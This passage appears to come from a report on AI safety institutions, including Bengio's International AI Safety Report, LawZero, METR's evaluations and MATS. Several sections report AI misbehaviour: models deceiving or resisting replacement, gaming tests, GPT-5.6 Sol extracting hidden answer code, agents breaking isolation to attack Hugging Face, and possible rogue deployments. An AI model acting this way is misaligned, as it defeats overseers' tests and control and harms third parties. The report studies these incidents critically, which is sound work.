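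The Trump administration was more hostile to Anthropic than to CSET. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would benefit it. Groups outside the government have attacked the donors. One is Build American AI, which campaigns against strict AI rules and is linked to a political fund backed by AI investors. The group's director, Nathan Leamer, told the New York Post that a "huge ecosystem" was promoting AI doom with no regard for the consequences.

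The same article used figures from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, which claimed that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, called the Post's presentation deceptive. The first figure is a poor measure of spending on AI, because Coefficient Giving spends heavily on global health and other causes. The report also combined donations to politicians and grants to safety organisations into a single total of $611 million, although paying for a candidate's advertisements is quite different from paying a researcher's salary.

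Republicans in Congress have nevertheless kept asking for CSET's help. Toner and Hannas both testified to Republican-led committees in 2025. That autumn, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, gave the main speech at a CSET conference about the Chinese military contracts. Owen Daniels, one of Toner's co-authors on *Decoding Intentions*, told the BBC that parts of Trump's AI Action Plan resembled recommendations CSET had made to the government.

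Concern about China probably explains much of this welcome. Republicans who dislike AI regulation may still want to know what the Chinese army is buying. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill in 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The Senate included the proposal in its annual defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the final law.

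## Yoshua Bengio, Mila and the International AI Safety Report

Since late 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has led the International AI Safety Report, a scientific report for about thirty governments. It summarises what researchers know about the most capable AI systems, the risks they pose and how to reduce those risks. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it is meant to help governments agree on rules by first helping them agree on the facts.

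Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. That November, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present agreed to support a report on the science of AI safety, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice about the project, mentions his Turing Award and his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. His university post probably also helped, since many scientists of his standing had ties to the companies the report would discuss.

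### Who writes it, and who has the last word

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio, as chair, decides what the report covers, appoints the writers and senior advisers, and settles the final wording.

Governments take part through an advisory panel. Each country that Britain invited to the Bletchley summit can nominate one member, as can the European Union, the UN and the OECD. The panel comments on drafts and must meet at least twice for each report. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of members from July 2025, China nominated a professor at its Academy of Sciences, Kenya nominated an official from its technology ministry, and Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony.

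A secretariat handles the report's administration. In 2026 it had nine people from UK AISI and five from Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded. The secretariat helps him recruit writers, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits, so it may have more influence on the text than its title suggests.

According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read early drafts of the latest edition. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then read a combined draft. These reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, GovAI and RAND. The writers considered the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate.

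If panel members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat look for a compromise. If they can't find one, Bengio decides, and a dissenting member can ask him to print the objection. The interim report of May 2024 includes one such objection, from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. The two later editions have no section for dissent. The panel may have been satisfied with them, or its members may have seen little point in objecting in an appendix.

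The UK government said it had drawn on the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the UN's member states. But the IPCC gives governments much more power over the text. Scientists write its full reports, and government delegates then negotiate the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on it. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full report. The negotiations take days and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved every line can't easily dispute the summary afterwards.

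Bengio's method is quicker, and no government can delete a finding it dislikes. But governments have only commented on the text, so they can ignore it without contradicting themselves. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views.

Britain could end the project more easily than any other country could, because it commissioned the report, provides most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a permanent international home for the report. They had apparently not found one by February 2026, when UK AISI staff were still doing the secretariat's work.

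### Three editions, two findings

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) came out six months after the Bletchley summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert contributors | 75 | 96 | over 100 |
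| Countries on the panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Input from AI companies | excluded | reviewed drafts | reviewed drafts |
| Bias, privacy, copyright and environment | covered | covered | mostly left to others |

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's panel member worked for Sony. He then invited companies to submit evidence, because they do much of the research on the risks of their own models.

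The report's findings on biological weapons show how the evidence has changed. The May 2024 report found no strong evidence that current AI systems helped people to make them. The few available studies did not clearly show that a model was more useful than the internet. By January 2025, a model in some experiments had sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than human experts with internet access did, and one company had raised its best model's biological risk rating from low to medium. A year later, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

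These later findings are more worrying, but they don't show that an attack has become much more likely. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 says it is still hard to judge how much these obstacles matter. The report also relied partly on the companies' own decisions. It is careful for a company to add safeguards when it cannot rule out a danger, but outsiders can learn little from that about how large the danger is.

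The second finding concerns loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. All three editions concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause this. In both 2024 and 2025, experts disagreed about whether it was plausible even for future systems. The 2025 edition reported modest progress in relevant abilities such as programming, hacking and evading human oversight.

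The International AI Safety Report added in February 2026 that models had become better at telling a test from real use and more often exploited loopholes in tests. Testers could miss a dangerous ability if a model behaves differently during a test. This also weakens the report's reassurance about current systems, which depends partly on such tests.

### Tone, experts and speed

Seoighe mainly objected that the interim report was too negative. He feared that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would take less notice as a result. He also wanted more on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission.

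The 2026 edition moved further away from what he had asked for. It concentrates on "emerging risks", those from the most capable systems, and drops the earlier chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and his colleagues reasonably argue that governments most need help where the evidence is thinnest, and that other bodies can cover the rest. The report still discusses harms that people already suffer, including scams and fake sexual images, as well as the effects of AI on jobs and on users' ability to think for themselves. But a minister who reads only this report will get a lopsided picture of how AI affects people.

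Bengio chooses the writers, which raises another problem because he is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI. But he has included people who disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton have argued that many claims about AI are exaggerated, and Kapoor was a writer and Narayanan a senior adviser for both full reports. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects fairly modest economic gains from AI, was another adviser.

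Many other contributors come from the institutes in the earlier chapters. Stuart Russell has advised on every edition. GovAI's Ben Garfinkel helped write the January 2025 edition, and two researchers from Forethought helped write the next. Allan Dafoe, Helen Toner, Anders Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh commented on it informally. Some of this overlap is unavoidable in a small field, and Bengio would have lost a good deal of expertise by leaving these people out. But because of it, officials shouldn't treat the report as a fully independent check on what those institutes publish.

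The report has also lagged behind the technology. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had beaten every earlier model on several of the hardest tests. One was a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to remember that AI had improved since the team wrote the risk assessments.

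The team now publishes shorter Key Updates between the full editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, came out in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and what they meant for the risks. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced another in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. According to *Yoshua Bengio* in Transformer, the first update argued that AI was advancing far too fast for one annual report. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, which would be too slow to be useful for AI. Bengio's schedule is faster but still leaves gaps, since the 2026 edition uses only evidence published before December 2025.

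### What governments have done with it

Governments have given the report plenty of publicity. Bengio's team presented the interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024, published the first full edition just before the Paris summit in February 2025 and released the second in time for the Delhi summit a year later. Ministers from Britain, France, South Korea and India have written forewords. The Australian industry department put the latest edition on its website (Australian Government, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). Australia had agreed to do roughly this, since panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home.

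None of this connects the report to a particular law, parliamentary recommendation or clause in a summit declaration. Officials may have used it without citing it, as they often do with background reading, but its influence is less well documented than that of CSER's evidence to the House of Lords. The report also makes no recommendations for ministers to accept or reject, as a parliamentary committee's report can. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties from the Delhi summit, but that such meetings help countries to coordinate informally.

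Officials who read only the publicity may also get a different impression of what AI agents can do. The 2026 report says that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A press release from the same day, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), refers to some tasks that take multiple hours and omits the word "reliably". Both statements can be true, because a model may complete a long task occasionally and a short one nearly every time, but a busy minister is more likely to see the longer figure.

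### The United States and the UN panel

Saif Khan, formerly of CSET and by then at the Commerce Department, represented the United States on the panel for the first two editions. In July 2025 the British government's list of panel members still included an American, a Commerce Department lawyer. But the United States is missing from the 2026 report, and Bengio confirmed that the country had declined to back it. This fits the second Trump administration's attitude to international agreements on AI, as it had also refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Britain had refused to sign too.

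American universities and companies still took part, and China remained on the panel. The administration's absence gave it no power over the text, whereas under the IPCC's rules a government with serious objections could have held up the summary. But the report has lost the official backing of the government with the most power over the leading AI companies, most of which are American.

The UN has meanwhile set up its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from all regions. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before delegates from the UN's 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals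 a widening US-China divide*, the report informed that meeting.

The UN panel has a much broader scope. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. Bengio narrowed the International AI Safety Report partly to complement the panel's work, so the UN may supply some of what Seoighe found missing. The panel might also give Britain a reason to stop supporting a separate report. That would probably be a loss, since a panel covering seven areas has less room for technical questions such as whether models can recognise when they are being tested.

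Bengio's reports describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The UN panel's press release described almost the same problem. This similarity is not good evidence that the International AI Safety Report influenced the panel, because the two are connected through Bengio, who may have brought the idea with him.

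### Mila

Mila grew out of a research group that Bengio started at the Université de Montréal in 1993. It is now a non-profit that brings together researchers from that university, McGill and two associated Montreal schools, Polytechnique and HEC. The professors keep their university posts and their students earn university degrees, so Mila has some of the protection that CHAI has in Berkeley. Mila also runs its own administration.

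The Canadian and Quebec governments provide much of Mila's funding. In 2017 Canada chose Mila and institutes in Toronto and Edmonton as the three national institutes in its C$125 million AI strategy. Companies also pay to become partners, which gives them access to Mila's scientists and a chance to recruit its students. Some have put their own researchers in Mila's building.

Most of Mila's researchers work on AI in general rather than safety, including its uses in medicine and climate science. A government that wants local jobs and start-ups therefore has a reason to fund Mila even if it cares little about catastrophic risk. That probably makes Mila more secure than the Oxford institutes were. But governments and companies don't fund Mila mainly for warnings about AI, and Mila also trains people who go on to build more capable systems.

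### LawZero and an AI without goals

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. He had become alarmed by experiments in which AI models deceived people or tried to avoid replacement, and he wanted to work on an alternative to the autonomous agents that companies were racing to build. LawZero started at Mila but has its own staff and funding, which lets it hire engineers for a single project and keep some distance from companies and governments. It began with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, who also helped found CSER.

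Bengio had set out the plan that February in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, written with colleagues including Michael Cohen, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute. They proposed a "Scientist AI", which would be designed to understand the world, with no goal of changing it. It would treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, work out possible explanations for it and estimate how likely each one is, whereas chatbots learn to imitate what people write. If thousands of websites repeated a false medical claim, for example, it should be able to conclude that the claim was popular and probably wrong.

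Such a system could help scientists choose experiments and monitor other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that chance was above a set limit. The limit would have to be very low. If it were one in a thousand, and an agent took 1,000 actions that each independently carried exactly that risk, the chance of at least one serious harm would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

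Russell wants a machine to be unsure what people want so that it has a reason to accept correction. Bengio's proposal avoids the need for such a reason by giving the machine no goals of its own. But someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most likely achieve some aim and carrying out the answers. The proposal also depends on the machine's estimates being right, including for actions that nobody has tried. Companies can make a great deal of money from agents, so LawZero would have to persuade them to add, or governments to require, a safeguard that might make their products slower and more expensive.

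LawZero gives Bengio a stake in the debate, since donors are more likely to support it if they believe that ordinary AI agents are dangerous. He discloses the connection, and the 2026 report lists LawZero beside his name. His many official roles are a larger problem. He helped lead the drafting of the European code, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it appears, as it is among advisers who share a funder.

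## METR: an independent non-profit that tests companies' models

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what the most capable AI models can do when they work on their own. Its staff carry out the kind of tests that Bengio's reports summarise. Beth Barnes, the former CHAI intern who had left OpenAI, founded METR, which began as the evaluations team of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In March 2023 the team reported on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. That September it announced that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate organisation called METR, according to METR's *Updates*. The separation was probably easier than GovAI's departure from Oxford, because ARC had incubated the team.

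METR wants to find out whether developers are on course to lose control of their AI agents. This work requires access to models and records that only the developers have.

### Donors supply the money, companies supply the models

METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations or risk assessments. Barnes has said that METR puts independence first. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

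Philanthropists fund METR instead. The first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that donors committed about $38 million to a joint project with RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, about six times what GovAI spent in 2025. The incomplete list of donors on METR's website includes UK AISI but not Coefficient Giving. The European AI Office pays METR a smaller amount for technical advice. METR needs a lot of money partly because it competes with AI companies for staff.

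METR depends on developers for some of the access it needs. Anyone can pay to test a public model, but only its developer can provide an unreleased version or one without the usual safeguards. The developer also controls access to the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download.

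Companies also give METR free use of their models, sometimes in large amounts. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026, along with about $600,000 worth of credits that a model developer had provided for free. METR is open about these gifts and could now afford to replace many of them, but it would have more trouble replacing a company's permission to see an unreleased model.

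### What METR's staff may say

METR has six levels of confidentiality, from public information to secrets that only a few employees may know. METR (2026) explains that when a company shares an unreleased model, staff give it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing it can see its output. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. They learn that even denying access to a model can reveal something, because people may then draw conclusions when someone doesn't deny it.

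METR employees may not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. They may say that a particular company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to some capability. These rules make it easier for companies to trust METR, but they also restrict what some of the outsiders who know most about unreleased models can say about them.

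METR negotiates publication terms for each piece of work. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text (METR, 2026). Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, but OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on such information.

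METR had obtained better terms for a larger study earlier that year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and none of them had the right to approve the public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company could remove non-public information about itself. A company could also withdraw at any point before approving the use of its information, without METR telling anyone, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and withdrew.

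### How a set of test results becomes one number

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times people doing a range of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model and records how often it succeeds at each. It fits a logistic curve to the results. This S-shaped curve falls from near 100 per cent success for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones.

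Suppose a model gets these results:

| Time a person needs | Model's success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 11% | 1 to 8 |

Each time the task becomes four times longer, the odds of success fall to a quarter. The curve through these points is p = 1/(1 + t/2), where p is the chance of success and t is the time in hours. It reaches 50 per cent at t = 2, so the model has a time horizon of two hours, even though none of the tasks takes two hours. Real results don't lie exactly on a curve like this, so METR finds the one that fits them best. The general formula is p = 1/(1 + (t/H)ᵏ), where H is the horizon and k determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

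The model fails a third of one-hour tasks, and someone who needs it to succeed 80 per cent of the time can rely on it only for tasks of up to half an hour. People easily misread the result as meaning that the model works for two hours at a time.

The measure became famous because the horizon has grown so fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

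Forecasters can extend the line to guess when AI systems will handle projects that take people weeks or months. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure the best available benchmark for this purpose. Policymakers can find the same idea in the International AI Safety Report, which describes what agents can do by how long the work would take a person.

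Witkin thinks they should trust it much less. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check and do not require working with anyone else, and mistakes on them rarely carry a penalty. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people were unusually slow, every horizon would be too long. The growth rate would still be right if all the times were too long by the same factor, but not if that factor were larger for long tasks than for short ones.

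Companies' own records suggest a wide gap between how models perform in tests and in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that in real research at OpenAI and Google, models can handle only much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies. He writes that the length of task models could complete 80 per cent of the time in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's measure predicted.

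METR had found a similar gap itself in a randomised trial. Experienced programmers worked on their own software projects and could use early-2025 AI tools for some tasks but not others. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster (METR, 2025). The tools have changed a great deal since then, but the trial is still a good reason not to treat benchmark scores or programmers' own impressions as measures of productivity.

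### When the tasks run out

The method works only if the set includes tasks that the model usually fails. In the example above, the 16-hour tasks help show where success drops below half. If the model had passed most of them, METR would have had to guess how far the curve extended.

By early 2026 this had become a serious problem. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein, a METR researcher, as writing that when METR called the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it".

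GPT-5.6 Sol caused another difficulty because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer.

| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
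| As success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR said that none of these was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of its rivals on software tasks. That conclusion may well have been right, but METR's own test had not settled the question, so METR had to rely partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

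### If a model can do this, then the company must do that

METR's early work also influenced the form of companies' safety frameworks. In September 2023 it described what it called responsible scaling policies, in which a company makes conditional commitments. For example, a company might promise that once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it won't release the model until it can reliably block such requests, and that it will pause if it can't do so in time.

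This approach is appealing because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. A company that thinks the danger is distant loses little by making the promise.

METR says it prototyped the idea and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. By February 2025, its list of companies with published frameworks included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic still uses METR's term, Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own framework, though the shared name does not show who had the idea first. For the other companies, METR's influence is harder to separate from the effect of the promises they made in Seoul and the advice they got from GovAI and others.

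A conditional commitment depends on a test that can show when a model has crossed the threshold, and METR can no longer measure the strongest models reliably with its existing tasks. It also depends on the company keeping its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause. METR can criticise such a change but cannot prevent it.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR while it was still investigating. The outside team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. OpenAI did not pay them, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 of free credits.

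They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. This was too much to read in the time they had, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They mistook one leading agent's name for a phase of a project until the third visit, so a two-day investigation would have left that error in the report.

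OpenAI set the dates the team could examine. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication and could not vouch for its contents.

The team could describe the broad scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the team's private report. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on the text. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

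Those conclusions were embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, though *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that the company had still not disclosed everything.

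According to The Decoder, METR said that outsiders conducting investigations of this kind should be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. At OpenAI, METR got the transcripts and could question staff, but could not examine the earlier training incidents, which might have helped explain the agents' behaviour.

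### Evaluators inside the companies

METR was already working on a longer investigation at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied the company's data on training and computing power, looked at test results for unreleased models and interviewed staff, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR roughly estimated that the use of AI in the company's research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

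In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. It also warned that its main index could exaggerate the real improvement, because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Naam's point about the difference between tests and research applies here too.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anyone worried about a race to build AI should take that argument seriously. But the removal leaves the public to trust METR's judgement on a question where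 Anthropic has a strong interest in the answer.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's promise was part of a proposal to control the pace of AI development, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out on 12 September. McCandlish wrote in November that METR's investigation had begun well before Anthropic's promise and was separate from it, so the investigation does not count as the promise's first result.

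In October METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing whether OpenAI could detect misbehaviour by its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks doing similar work at Anthropic, at an Anthropic employee's suggestion. Temporary visits like these therefore do not show that either company has kept its September promise. A permanent arrangement would offer more if evaluators could stay after finding something unwelcome and could publish it.

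### Does voluntary access make METR lenient?

A reader of METR's Frontier Risk Report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR's own account supports much of this criticism. In the report, METR admits that it challenged companies' redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR also acknowledged that, while writing about OpenAI's agents, it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The worry affected some of its decisions about the text, though METR stood by its conclusions.

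METR has nevertheless often published findings that are inconvenient for the companies. The Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), but not ones that would have been hard to shut down. METR also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, even though OpenAI had a right to review the text.

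The clearest example of METR's influence is its review of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and prepared a second version of its review to cover the changes. This is better evidence of influence than a company's polite thanks, although correcting a document is a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

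METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research. Its overall view of GPT-5.6 Sol was similarly reassuring. The November report on Anthropic is an exception to what a critic could see as a pattern of harsh details and comfortable conclusions. Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, includes her comment. RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own assessment of where it stood against the policy.

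METR therefore seems to soften its wording and leave out some details, but shows little sign of reversing its conclusions to please companies. Published reports can't settle this, because a company that expected a damaging finding could have refused access or quietly withdrawn. Some of METR's readers want the law to require AI companies to let investigators in after serious incidents, as American airlines must after a crash. METR has warned that the public should not treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight.

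## Where alumni go: fellowships and the UK AI Security Institute

METR's researchers are among the mentors at MATS, a fellowship that has become one of the main ways into technical AI safety. MATS grew out of a student initiative at Stanford University and later became independent. When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years and said about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security.

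That would be about 357 people, nearly a third of the roughly 1,100 who worked full time in the field in September 2025. The comparison is rough because the 1,100 covered only staff at organisations, and some alumni work alone. But if the 80 per cent figure is roughly correct, the fellowship has trained a large part of the field.

### Twelve weeks with a mentor

MATS fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project in Berkeley, in London or at home, depending on where their mentor works. In 2026 each got a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, housing, meals and travel, and help from a research manager. About three-quarters of fellows stay for a funded extension of six to twelve months. The mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, GovAI, RAND and METR, so fellows may work with a future employer during the programme.

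About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. According to MATS's analysis of its selection process, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and then helped to score the rest. About 600 people reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors. The mentors' teams ranked them, and the highest-ranked applicants got offers.

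For applicants who wanted to do experimental research, the score was 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S, where R is research skills, T is technical ability and S is soft skills. MATS first multiplied R by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one.

Suppose two applicants both earn 80 out of 100 on everything. The one with directly relevant experience keeps a score of 80, while the one from a distant field drops to 64. Even with full marks for technical ability and soft skills, the second applicant would reach only 74. A mentor with 12 weeks to finish a project has good reason to prefer someone who can start at once, but the formula makes it harder for people to enter from fields the mentors don't know.

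### Do 80 per cent stay in the field?

MATS did not explain the 80 per cent figure in its advertisement, but an earlier survey gave a similar result. In 2024, 72 alumni replied to a MATS survey, 46 per cent of those it covered, and 78 per cent of them were working on AI alignment. The share among all the alumni surveyed was therefore between about 36 per cent (0.46 × 0.78), if none of the non-respondents were doing so, and about 90 per cent, if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range and somewhat below 78 per cent, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

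"Working on AI safety" can also mean different things. A follow-up of 18 people, about five months after they finished a MATS extension in July 2024, found that 11 were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three had not found a job. A third of the 18 were doing independent research, which often means living on a short grant. Almost all of those who had shared their plans before leaving had hoped to join an existing organisation. Many also wanted to work for a frontier AI company. None of those who had planned to do so had clearly succeeded, although one took a technical job unrelated to safety at such a company.

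MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies from its 446 fellows, a response rate of about 28 per cent. It concludes that from 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent of respondents, depending on the cohort, worked for an AI safety organisation. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to reply, and treats the answers as an upper limit on its impact.

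The accompanying table does not fit that conclusion, since it gives 83 to 100 per cent for every cohort. For one group of 18, it lists 94 per cent at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at frontier companies. Both figures could be right only if almost everyone's employer counted as both types. The table probably contains an error, so it is not a reliable guide to where alumni work.

The survey is more useful on what people thought they had gained. They mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS concluded that alumni credited contacts and credentials more than skills, which is true if the last three answers are added together. If a fellowship mainly improves people's CVs, it may determine which of several able candidates gets a job without increasing the number who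 can do it.

MATS also says that about 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. One of them is Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive people. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Few alumni are this direct about what would have happened otherwise. But Hobbhahn is also a MATS mentor, and MATS used his remark in an advertisement.

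### A dataset of 647 fellows

Someone outside the programmes tried to trace fellows without surveys, by examining the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, all meant to lead more or less directly to a job. Just over half of the fellows were from MATS and GovAI. The compiler used AI tools to extract the information, then judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety.

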